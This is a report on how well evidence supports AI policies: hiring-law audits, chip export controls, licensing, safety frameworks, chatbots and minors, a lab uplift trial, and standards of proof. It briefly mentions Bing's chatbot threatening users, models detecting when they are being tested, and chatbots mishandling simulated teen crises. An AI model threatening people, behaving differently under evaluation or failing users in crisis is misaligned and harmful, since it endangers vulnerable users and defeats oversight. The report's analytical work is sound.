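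The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city agency had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. When they made test calls to the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, 75% never reached the agency. The agency agreed to most of the recommended changes. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) has since required a study of how such tools affect employees.

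Better enforcement would not help if the law requires auditors to measure the wrong thing. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined the records of Barcelona's public employment agency. Women were 51.5% of registrants and 49.8% of those hired, so a check of the overall result, like the one New York requires, would find no significant disparity. But one sex was shortlisted at 79% of the other's rate for jobs with mid-range salaries, and at 76% for full-time jobs.

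### Why some audits changed behaviour

In Gujarat, whether a plant needed an audit depended on its products and the volume and destination of its waste water, all of which an inspector can check. Under New York's Local Law 144, whether an employer needs one depends on how much weight a recruiter gives to a score, which an outsider can rarely see. Gujarat's pollution board also punished plants for high readings, whereas a New York employer can publish a very low impact ratio and still comply with the law.

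Illinois avoids New York's first problem because its audit requirement depends on a developer's revenue, which is hard to dispute. But an auditor chosen and paid by the developer would still have the conflict of interest that the economists found in Gujarat.

An older study shows that large improvements can follow an audit without any legal requirement. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software for identifying a person's sex, using 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from African and European countries. They published the results with the companies' names. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test on newer versions of the software and added two companies that the first audit had not named. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women, for whom the software had performed worst.

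| Company | Named in the first audit? | First audit | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

The auditors chose the companies, took no money from them and needed no permission to publish, so they had none of the incentives that corrupted the Gujarat audits. The three named companies all released new versions within months and made fewer errors than the two unnamed companies, which suggests that public embarrassment worked.

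The evidence is weaker than a randomised trial would provide, because nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in the first round, and they may have been improving just as fast from a worse starting point. The named companies also knew how the researchers had tested them, so they could have tuned their software to do well on similar photographs. The study measured accuracy rather than harm, and more accurate software could do more harm if, for example, the police used it for surveillance.

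Nobody could run a trial like Gujarat's to measure the effect of AI audits on rare disasters. In the invented example at the start, audits cut the yearly chance of a major incident from 2% to 1.8%. The number of years of observation needed, both with audits and without them, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference is roughly

n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / D²

where p is the average of the two probabilities and D is the difference between them. With p at 0.019 and D at 0.002, n is about 73,000 years. Researchers would have to count something more common, such as near misses, or safety problems that developers fix before release. They would then need to assume that fewer near misses mean fewer disasters.

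### Did export controls slow Chinese AI?

The United States first restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. It tightened the rules a year later, after Nvidia designed slower versions to comply with them. In 2025 it blocked and then allowed sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, and in January 2026 it opened a route to licensed sales of the more powerful H200. Researchers measuring the effect of the controls are therefore studying a policy that has changed several times.

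They also don't know how many chips China received. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought about 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Licences are an unreliable guide to legal sales because Beijing has at times discouraged Chinese companies from buying chips Washington allowed.

There is better evidence on how far Chinese models trail American ones. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the gap had averaged seven months since 2023, and had varied between four and 14 months. The effect of the controls is the difference between this gap and the counterfactual one. Three readers could accept the seven-month figure and reach different conclusions:

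| Assumed gap without controls | Implied effect of the controls |
|---|---|
| 2 months | Slowed Chinese developers by 5 months |
| 7 months | No effect |
| 9 months | Helped Chinese developers catch up by 2 months |

The last row could be true if a shortage of chips pushed Chinese developers to find more efficient methods. People who hold this view often cite DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a strong model, V3, in December 2024. DeepSeek reported that the final training run used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips and cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments.

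Supporters of the controls interpret the case differently. The H800 was a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China, and the United States didn't ban its export there until October 2023. V3 may therefore show a loophole in the first rules rather than a failure of the later ones. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not a lack of money. His statement is evidence that the controls hindered the company, but it doesn't show by how much.

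Even perfect information about China's chips would not settle the matter. Suppose that a Chinese developer has a fifth of the computing power of the leading American company, knows the same methods and gets no more chips. It can match the leader's current model once the computation required for that model has fallen five-fold. The wait in years is

ln 5 / ln f

where f is the factor by which the requirement falls each year. At three of the published rates, the wait is about 18 months (if f is 3), 11 months (if f is 6) or six months (if f is 20). Someone who believes the highest of these rates would find a seven-month gap about as large as the chip shortage should produce. Someone who believes the lowest would find it surprisingly small, and might suspect smuggling, rented chips abroad or copying from American models.

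Economists would normally compare Chinese developers with a similar group that could buy chips freely, but no such group exists. European developers can buy them, and their best models have generally trailed the best Chinese ones. This suggests that access to chips isn't the only thing that matters, although European companies also differ in funding and staff. A more promising comparison would be between Chinese companies that had stockpiled many chips before the rules changed and similar companies that had not. If the first group later built better models, that would be evidence that the controls held back the second. Such a study would need reliable figures on each company's chips, which Chinese developers have little reason to publish.

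### What licensing has done in other occupations

Nobody has yet licensed frontier models, so the closest measurements are of occupational licensing. The economists Kleiner and Soltas (2023) compared occupations that some American states license and others don't. They estimated that licensing reduces the total benefit that workers and customers get from an occupation by about 12%. They also estimated that if licensing adds $10 to the price of a service, customers value the improvement in quality at about $8.

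Studies of licensing in single occupations have found anything from clear benefits to none. Between 1900 and 1940, American states and cities began to license midwives at different times. Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) used these differences in timing to estimate that licensing reduced maternal deaths by roughly 7%. Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024) studied a large online market for home improvements, such as painting and plumbing. Stricter licensing rules were associated with less competition and higher prices, but not with more satisfied customers.

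This may be because a licence helps most when customers can't judge quality and a mistake is deadly. A homeowner can see a bad paint job and read reviews, but a pregnant woman in 1910 had little way of knowing whether a midwife was competent. The same reasoning may also explain what Kleiner, Marier and colleagues (2016) found when they studied nurse practitioners. Stricter limits on what these nurses could do without a doctor raised the price of a child's check-up by 3% to 16%, with no sign that they reduced infant deaths or malpractice insurance premiums. Nurse practitioners already had to be trained and licensed, so the extra restrictions may have had little left to improve.

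As with midwifery, buyers can't easily judge the dangers of frontier AI. But a licence for midwives could require training already known to save lives, whereas researchers still disagree about which tests identify a dangerous model. AI can also harm people other than the buyer. Kleiner and Soltas infer quality from what customers are willing to pay, so their method would show almost no benefit from a licence that prevented an epidemic among strangers. Their 12% loss is therefore a poor estimate of the overall effect of AI licensing.

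The evidence on prices is also hard to apply to AI. Occupational licensing reduces competition among thousands of workers, while the cost of training frontier models already limits the number of developers. Requiring a licence might add little to that barrier, or it might keep out one of the few companies able to challenge the leaders. Price estimates for painters and nurses can't establish which is more likely.

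### Scores for companies' own promises

After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these documents on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

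The scores depend on the choice of standard. The researchers work or have worked for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI companies, and they based their criteria on an earlier framework (Campos et al., 2025). They accept that AI risk management is young and that low scores may be natural at this stage. But a company could do much better, scoring 54%, if it adopted the best practice found in any of the twelve frameworks for each criterion.

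Companies could close some of the gaps without solving any open technical problem. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. No company scored above 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Some companies also weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why.

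Stelling and colleagues scored what companies promised, and acknowledge that a framework may not reflect what a company does. A company might be careful in practice despite a vague framework, or ignore a detailed one. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring whether companies keep their promises. It examined 16 companies that had made eight promises to the US government in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half.

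The weakest area was protecting model weights from theft, for which 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The researchers could count only what companies had disclosed, so a company with excellent security that said nothing about it would also score zero. As with New York's hiring law, an outsider who finds no evidence of compliance can't tell whether the company failed to comply. Neither study compares companies that made promises with similar companies that didn't, so neither shows whether the promises changed companies' behaviour.

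Governments are beginning to make these promises enforceable. California can fine large developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own frameworks, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. These fines give companies a reason to promise less. Most of the frameworks already use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. An auditor would find it almost impossible to show that a company had broken a promise that it "may consider" a pause.

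## Public health and the standard of proof for acting

The evidence on audits, licences and export controls ranges from a randomised trial in Gujarat to estimates that rest on assumptions about what would have happened without the policy. Public health researchers often face a similar mixture and have formal methods for judging how far to trust each kind of study. They disagree about how strong the evidence must be before a government acts, and AI researchers are now having much the same argument.

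### How GRADE rates evidence

The World Health Organization and many other health bodies use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies start at low, because only trials assign treatment purely by chance.

Hormone therapy is a well-known example of the difference. In observational studies, women who took hormones after menopause had fewer heart attacks than women who didn't. In 2002, a trial of more than 16,000 American women found slightly more heart disease among those who took a common combination of hormones. A likely explanation is that the women who had chosen hormones were healthier and richer to begin with.

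Reviewers then adjust the starting rating. They lower it if the studies had serious flaws, contradicted each other or gave imprecise estimates, or if unfavourable results seem to have gone unpublished. They also lower it for "indirectness", meaning that the studies covered different people, treatments or outcomes from the ones in question. They would lower the Gujarat trial's rating for this reason if someone cited it in support of AI audits.

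Reviewers can also rate observational evidence more highly, mainly when an effect is very large or grows with the dose. In 1964, without randomized trials of long-term smoking, the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men, partly because the average male smoker had nine to ten times the risk of a non-smoker and heavy smokers had at least 20 times the risk.

GRADE separates the certainty of the evidence from the strength of the recommendation. When making a recommendation, a panel also considers harms, costs, fairness and what patients value. It may strongly recommend a treatment on low-certainty evidence if the treatment might save lives and does little harm. Low certainty about an AI policy therefore does not settle whether the policy is worth having.

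### Surveillance and natural experiments

People have to notice a harm before they can test a remedy for it. Doctors and drug companies report suspected side effects to regulators, who look for patterns. Few similar reporting systems exist for ordinary users of AI. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when a chatbot gives someone harmful medical advice, no record exists outside the company and the user has no channel for reporting it.

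Reports alone can't show how common a harm is, because that also requires knowing how many people were exposed. Companies' usage data leave out everyone who doesn't use the product. In *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Parikh, McCormick and colleagues compare relying on such data to studying the effects of smoking only among people who buy cigarettes. They found no nationally representative survey that links AI use to health.

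They also distinguish personal exposure, such as asking a chatbot about a symptom, from ambient exposure, such as waiting longer in an emergency department because an algorithm ranked other patients first. A person who has never used a chatbot can still have ambient exposure. Education and parental controls can change personal exposure, but patients can't opt out of a hospital's algorithm, so ambient exposure calls for regulation.

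Population surveys can show which groups would be harmed first if an AI system went wrong. Parikh and colleagues analysed a survey of 1,163 American adults in which 30% of Black respondents used AI for health purposes, compared with 16% of white and 9% of Hispanic respondents. The groups were small, so the exact figures are uncertain. If chatbots give bad medical advice, a national average could hide a serious problem among the people who rely on them most.

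Parikh and colleagues use depression among teenagers to show how researchers might study long-term harm. Researchers would recruit 13- to 17-year-olds without a diagnosis of depression, record their chatbot use for a year and count new cases. They would have to allow for the possibility that teenagers who are already becoming depressed seek out chatbots, which could make a harmless product look dangerous. The chatbot might also change during the year.

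A new law can provide a natural experiment. Suppose hospital visits for self-harm among teenagers fall from 50 to 44 per 10,000 in states that adopt a chatbot law, and from 50 to 48 in states that don't. The estimated effect of the law is a fall of four visits per 10,000, because a fall of two would probably have happened anyway. The estimate is reliable only if the law doesn't affect the other states. A company that redesigned its chatbot nationwide to satisfy one state would protect teenagers in the comparison states too, and the study would underestimate the law's effect.

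### The hierarchy of controls and chatbots used by minors

Workplace safety specialists rank protective measures by how little they depend on people being careful. This ranking, called the hierarchy of controls, puts removing a hazard at the top and protective equipment, such as earplugs, at the bottom, because workers forget to wear it. The table applies the hierarchy to minors' use of companion chatbots, which imitate a continuing relationship with the user.

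| Level | Noise in a factory | Companion chatbots and minors |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Stop using the noisy machine | Bar minors from companion chatbots |
| Substitution | Buy a quieter machine | Offer a chatbot that helps with schoolwork but doesn't act as a friend |
| Engineering controls | Enclose the machine | Build in crisis detection and remove features that encourage attachment |
| Administrative controls | Limit hours near the machine | Require reminders that the chatbot isn't human, parental settings and written safety procedures |
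| Personal protection | Provide earplugs | Teach digital literacy |

The number of young people who ask chatbots for mental health advice is growing quickly. In a RAND survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025, 19.2% said they had done so, according to Advisory Board's *AMA sounds the alarm over youths turning to AI* (2026). In RAND's *Teens Are Turning to Chatbots for Mental Health Help* (2026), a commentary that calls for rules, one of the survey's researchers wrote that the figure was about one in eight a year earlier. The American Medical Association has also asked Congress to act.

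California's Senate Bill 243 relies mostly on administrative measures. Companies must disclose that a companion chatbot is artificial, periodically remind minors of this and keep a protocol for preventing suicide. In *When Compliance Is Not Safety*, Zavaleta-Monestel, Arguedas-Chacón and colleagues (2026) object that having a protocol is not evidence that a chatbot behaves safely. The researchers, who work at a hospital in Costa Rica, want independent auditors to test chatbots with standard scenarios of young people in crisis, publish the results and repeat the tests after every major update. They compare this to the continued monitoring of medicines and medical devices already on sale.

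The main evidence comes from *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, in which Brewster and colleagues (2025) sent simulated adolescent health crises to popular chatbots. Fewer than half of the answers were clinically appropriate, 60% recognised that the user needed further help, and 36% referred the user to a specific service. Companion chatbots did worse than general assistants. *Evaluating Generative AI Psychotherapy Chatbots Used by Youth* (Sobowale and colleagues, 2025) found that most therapy chatbots avoided openly harmful statements but handled severe mental health problems poorly.

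Other authors would start at the top of the hierarchy. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025) argues that treating companions as a public health matter would justify barring minors from them, just as regulators keep harmful medical products off the market. A commentary in Issues in Science and Technology, *Reducing the Potential Harms of AI Companions*, expresses doubt that anything short of prohibition would reliably protect minors. In *Beyond social media*, published in the European Journal of Public Health, Cali and van Kolfschooten (2026) make the broader proposal of including chatbots in the rules that protect adolescents' health online.

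*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, opposes both a chatbot ban for all minors and age checks for all users. It favours parental controls and digital literacy, which are near the bottom of the hierarchy, but also calls on policymakers to address conversations about suicide. The *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), from Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), takes a middle position by recommending that legislators regulate design features instead of content.

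The hierarchy ranks measures by reliability and largely leaves out what people lose when a hazard is removed. A factory that replaces a noisy machine can still make its product, but a teenager who loses a chatbot may have nobody else to talk to. If chatbots refer real teenagers in crisis at roughly the 36% rate found in the simulated crises, a ban that worked perfectly would increase referrals only if more than about 36% of those teenagers then found an adult or a helpline that referred them. Nobody appears to have measured that share. A ban might still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as preventing emotional dependence. The case for banning companions is stronger than the case for banning general assistants because companions perform worse.

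### A randomised trial of AI in the laboratory

The fear that chatbots could help amateurs make biological weapons rests largely on written tests, in which leading models outperform experts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested in a randomised trial whether the models' knowledge helps people do laboratory work. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

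The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the latest language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 could use the internet but not language models. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was success in all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

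Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Given the internet group's rate of 6.6%, that interval corresponds to a success rate with AI of about 1.6% to about 17%.

A reader may conclude from this result that the written tests exaggerated the danger and that AI gives novices at most a modest advantage. Specialists and superforecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group would succeed, compared with 12% of the internet group. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing that few people had succeeded. It estimated that AI multiplies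 the chance of success in a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Another reader may say that a trial with nine successes can't establish much. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the lower rates they observed, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the formula used above for rare incidents, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 320 people in each group, four times as many as took part. The intermediate results also favoured the AI group. For 21 of the 22 stages tracked, more people reached the stage in the AI group than in the internet group, and 69% of the AI group grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the internet group.

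Both readers describe the trial correctly. It is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but poor evidence that they made no difference. Under GRADE, the evidence would start at high certainty but probably lose one level for imprecision and another for indirectness, because the participants worked alone on simplified tasks and newer models have since appeared. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial to estimate the worst case. Whether a 1.4-fold increase would matter depends on how much damage one success could do, which the trial didn't measure.

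### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models, and said that regulation must rest on empirical evidence. The same year, Rishi Bommasani, then at Stanford, and 16 co-authors argued in an online essay that if policymakers wanted "highly committal policy", the risks motivating it should "meet a high evidentiary standard".

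Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that such a standard systematically neglects some dangers because the available evidence is biased. Companies reveal what suits them. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers study what they can easily measure, and there is no data on disasters that have never happened. Many AI researchers also work for, or take money from, the companies that regulation would affect.

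Casper and colleagues use tobacco as their main precedent. In 1965, a year after the Surgeon General's report, a cancer doctor told Congress that it should take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". They argue that the tobacco industry used such demands for evidence to delay regulation, and that AI companies could do the same. They also criticise the 2024 essay for not disclosing that five of its authors had industry ties. Public health researchers have begun to extend the study of tobacco lobbying to digital companies. *A Call for Broadening the Analysis of Corporate Political Activities* does this for social media.

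One weakness of the comparison with tobacco is that the evidence that smoking caused lung cancer was already strong by 1965, while the evidence for an AI catastrophe is still thin. The tobacco case shows that an industry can keep demanding proof long after the evidence is strong, but not that demanding proof before then is unreasonable.

Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do, such as a ban on releasing certain models, from "process" rules about how they work, such as duties to register models, document risks or report incidents. They accept that limited knowledge can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process rules. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine and the United States one. The Illinois Act has since added others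 at state level, including incident reporting.

Casper and colleagues may underestimate the drawbacks of process rules. They call the harm from registering too many models "practically negligible", but their list also includes independent risk assessments, which could cost several million dollars a year at the deeper levels that Brundage and colleagues describe. Paperwork can also create false confidence. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues raise this concern about chatbot laws, fearing that visible procedures will become "safety theatre". A documentation rule produces useful evidence only if someone checks the documents against what the system does.

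In July 2025, Bommasani and a larger group of 20 authors published a fuller argument in *Science*. They acknowledged that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries had exploited uncertainty. This time, the article disclosed several authors' ties to companies. They asked governments to encourage testing before release, require more disclosure, monitor harm afterwards and protect outside researchers from legal threats. Most of these proposals overlap with the 15 measures.

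The Science paper puts more weight on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people could already do with tools such as search engines. Hong and colleagues measured something close to this by giving both groups internet access. The Science paper also recommends defences that would be useful even if AI added little risk, such as stronger cybersecurity and attention to the companies that sell biological materials. Casper and colleagues are more concerned that demanding proof of marginal risk could delay action indefinitely.

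Health policy has GRADE to judge whether evidence is credible, but AI policy has no established equivalent. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes a role for the conference, one of the largest in AI research. The closest equivalent so far is the International AI Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues, whose writing group includes Bommasani and Casper. It describes the "evidence dilemma" of acting too early or too late but makes no policy recommendations, so its contributors don't have to agree on when to act.

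### False alarms and missed dangers

A government can act on a danger that turns out not to exist, or fail to act on one that is real. A stricter standard of proof makes the first error less likely and the second more likely. Better evidence can make both less likely, but collecting it takes time.

In 1976, American officials vaccinated about 45 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came. The vaccine was linked to roughly one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysing nerve disease, for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 cases. Someone who wants strong evidence before AI regulation can point out that precautions can also injure people who might otherwise have come to no harm. An unnecessary ban on chatbots could deprive teenagers of help, and an unnecessary licence could delay a useful medical model.

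The best answer is to choose measures that governments can reverse and to check whether they work. For example, JCOTS recommends that Virginia review its chatbot laws after passing them. But a review clause doesn't help people harmed before the review.

People who fear a missed danger argue that a good safety record can be misleading. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine flights before it exploded in 1986. Nine safe flights are weak evidence of safety, since a shuttle that failed on 28% of its flights would still have about a 5% chance of completing nine in a row. If a catastrophe would be irreversible, waiting for direct proof of the danger means acting too late, because the proof would be the catastrophe itself.

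An opponent can reply that this reasoning would justify restricting any technology for which someone can imagine a disaster. European law partly answers this objection. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that under the precautionary principle, governments may restrict a product when studies are inconclusive but a real threat to public health remains likely if the risk materialises. The restriction must be objective and non-discriminatory, and the EU's highest court has ruled that a purely hypothetical risk isn't enough. Lawyers can still disagree about whether the risk of an AI catastrophe is purely hypothetical, because nobody has observed such a catastrophe but laboratory tests have found some of the abilities that might cause one.

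A stronger version of the principle makes a technology's promoters prove that it is safe, as drug companies must before they sell a medicine. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of American state policy reports, presents this as an alternative to managing risks after adoption. The reports largely ignored the possibility of slowing or refusing AI. Since tests can't prove a general-purpose model safe, a regulator who applied this version strictly could block every release.

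### Why public health researchers disagree

Public health researchers have disagreed about e-cigarettes for over a decade. British health authorities encourage smokers to switch to them, while Australia restricts their sale to pharmacies. *Utilizing LLMs to Investigate the Disputed Role of Evidence* (2025) examines how the two countries have used evidence to make these policies.

Better trials haven't ended the disagreement over e-cigarettes. Reviewers at Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical research, gave the highest GRADE rating to the evidence that nicotine e-cigarettes help more smokers quit than patches or gum do. But the trials recruited smokers who wanted to quit, so they can't show how many teenagers who would never have smoked will take up vaping. British policy gives more weight to the smokers and Australian policy to the teenagers.

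The same split could develop over chatbots. A trial might show that a well-designed chatbot relieves depression in adults who volunteer to use it, without showing how companion chatbots affect lonely 14-year-olds. Two researchers who insist on trials could still disagree about what to do in the meantime. If companies have to prove that companion chatbots are safe, minors should stay off them until a trial succeeds, but if the government has to prove harm, minors may keep using them until a trial finds it.

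## How prior beliefs and value judgements change the verdict

Researchers who disagree about chatbots or e-cigarettes often accept the same trial results but differ in what they believed beforehand and in whom they most want to protect. Either difference can lead researchers to opposite verdicts on an AI policy, even if they all reason correctly. The next two subsections use invented numbers to show how.

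### Two readers of one study

Elena and Frank want to know whether mandatory audits reduce serious AI incidents. Elena starts with a 20% probability that they do, and Frank with 70%. Elena might be a computer scientist who has seen models detect when they are being tested, and Frank an epidemiologist who has spent his career on mandatory disease reporting. They then read a study that found fewer incidents among audited developers. Both think this result is three times as likely if audits work as if they don't.

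Bayes' rule is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × 3

Elena's odds rise from 0.25 (0.2 ÷ 0.8) to 0.75, which is a probability of 43%. Frank's rise from 2.33 to 7, or 88%. The gap between them narrows only from 50 percentage points to 45. Two more independent studies of the same strength would raise their probabilities to 87% and 98%, but AI policies rarely get three independent studies.

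### From a probability to a decision

Suppose that audits bring a benefit B if they work and nothing if they don't, and cost C either way. They are worth adopting when

q > C/B

where q is the probability that they work. If the benefit is $100 million a year, a cost of $30 million sets the bar at 0.3 and a cost of $50 million sets it at 0.5.

| Cost ÷ benefit | Elena before (20%) | Elena after (43%) | Frank before (70%) | Frank after (88%) |
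|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Reject | Adopt | Adopt | Adopt |
| 0.5 | Reject | Reject | Adopt | Adopt |
| 0.8 | Reject | Reject | Reject | Adopt |

At a ratio of 0.3, the study ends their disagreement. At 0.5, it changes neither verdict. At 0.8, both would have rejected audits before the study and only Frank accepts them after it, so good evidence creates a disagreement. The rule assumes a choice between adopting audits now and never adopting them. If waiting for another study would do little harm, Elena and Frank might both prefer to wait.

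People who agree on the probability that audits will work can still disagree about whether to adopt them. Suppose that audits cost $50 million and, if they work, bring $100 million in benefits, $60 million of which comes from preventing catastrophes. Elena and Frank both put the probability that audits will work at 43%. Elena counts every dollar equally, so she needs a probability above 50% ($50 million divided by $100 million) and rejects audits. Frank gives catastrophic losses double weight, which raises the benefit to $160 million and lowers his threshold to 31%, so he adopts them.

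The weight given to the future works in the same way, as does the curvature of utility in Jones's model of extinction risk. Suppose that $50 million spent on audits today would, if the audits work, prevent $250 million of damage in 30 years. At a discount rate of 1% a year, that damage counts as $185 million today, so the audits are worth funding if their chance of working is above 27%. At 4% it counts as $77 million, and the threshold rises to 65%. Two people who both put the chance at 43% would disagree if one used 1% and the other 4%, but they would agree if evidence raised both their estimates above 65%. At 6% the damage counts as $44 million, which is less than the cost, so even proof that audits work could not justify them.

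Elena and Frank agreed on how strong the study was, but real readers often don't, and their opinion of a study can depend on its conclusion. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) describes two experiments on this. In the classic one, psychologists reviewed a manuscript about students who had occupied a campus building. Its versions differed only in whether the activists had higher or lower well-being than other students. Left-leaning psychologists rated the manuscript more highly when the activists had higher well-being. In a later experiment, Norwegian researchers rated the design of a fictitious study more highly when its conclusion had left-liberal implications.

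Some of this behaviour may be reasonable, even though it looks like bias. Someone with good grounds for thinking that audits don't work should suspect a flaw in a study that finds they do. If Elena thought the study's result was only 1.5 times as likely when audits work as when they don't, and Frank thought it was five times as likely, they would end up 27% and 92% confident that audits work, further apart than before they read the study.

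### Economists, natural scientists and climate damage

Climate policy provides an early example of a large gap between disciplines. Nordhaus (1994), in *Expert opinion on climate change*, interviewed 19 social and natural scientists about the economic impact of global warming. He called both the range of their estimates and the differences between disciplines enormous, particularly the difference between mainstream economists and natural scientists. Nineteen people are too few to measure such a gap precisely. They were also estimating the effects of warming that nobody had yet observed, so their answers had to depend heavily on their prior beliefs.

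Some of the later disagreement concerned tipping points, at which part of the climate system, such as the Greenland ice sheet, changes abruptly. A scientific review concluded that several could occur this century. According to *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021), economists' estimates typically assume that none will occur before 2100. Nordhaus cited that same review to justify leaving tipping points out, so ignorance of the science doesn't explain the assumption. This account of his reasoning is hostile, but if it is fair, specialists in two fields drew opposite conclusions from the same review.

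Economists' published views have since changed. In 2015, the Institute for Policy Integrity, a research centre at New York University's law school, surveyed economists who had published on climate change in leading journals. They predicted far larger losses than those estimated in older surveys, according to Sustainable Brands' *Economists Say Climate Impacts Will Be Worse Than Previously Believed*. The institute invited 2,169 economists to its next survey, and 738 replied (Institute for Policy Integrity, 2021). They widely agreed that the benefits of reaching net-zero emissions by mid-century would probably justify the costs.

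Training in economics therefore doesn't commit anyone to low estimates of climate damage. But the surveys had different respondents, so they can't show whether economists changed their minds or economists who were more worried had begun to study the climate.

### Seventy-three teams and one dataset

Nordhaus's experts had little data, but researchers can disagree even when they all have the same dataset. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty*, recruited 161 researchers in 73 teams, mostly sociologists and political scientists. Every team used the same international surveys of attitudes to government to test the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policies. All who finished became co-authors whatever they found, so nobody needed a striking result to get published.

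The teams produced 1,253 statistical estimates. A quarter showed that immigration significantly reduced support, 17% showed that it significantly increased support, and the rest showed no significant effect. The teams also wrote 89 conclusions, with some teams giving one for each measure of immigration. They rejected the hypothesis in 54, supported it in 23 and called it untestable with these data in 12.

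Breznau and colleagues recorded the researchers' statistical skill, their knowledge of the topic, their attitudes to immigration and whether they expected the hypothesis to be true. Together, these explained at most 1.2% of the variation in the estimates. The choices that the organisers could identify in the teams' methods explained another 2.6%. About 95% remained unexplained, which Breznau and colleagues attribute to many small decisions that researchers barely notice making.

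Other experiments of this kind have also found wide variation. In one, 29 teams of analysts used the same dataset to test whether football referees were biased against darker-skinned players, and their results ranged from modestly negative to strongly positive. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* describes another experiment, in which 70 teams tested nine hypotheses on one set of brain scans and no two teams prepared the data in the same way.

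Part of the spread in the immigration study may come from a loosely worded question. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the teams tested several hypotheses. They had at least two measures of immigration and six of policy support, and immigration might affect support for pensions and housing, for example, differently. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they meant to imitate a common situation in social science, where researchers have a general hypothesis and some data that seem suitable. The hypothesis "audits reduce harm" is at least as loose. One team might count incidents reported and another vulnerabilities fixed, and each could be right about what it measured.

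Whether the researchers' politics influenced their estimates is still in dispute. Borjas and Breznau reanalysed the same 1,253 estimates and found that teams who favoured immigration tended to report more positive effects than teams who opposed it. The difference was equivalent to moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of the estimates, and five choices of method accounted for about two-thirds of it. They argue that the 2022 analysis missed this effect because it controlled for the teams' methods. If researchers' politics influence their methods, and the methods produce the results, holding the methods constant removes the effect.

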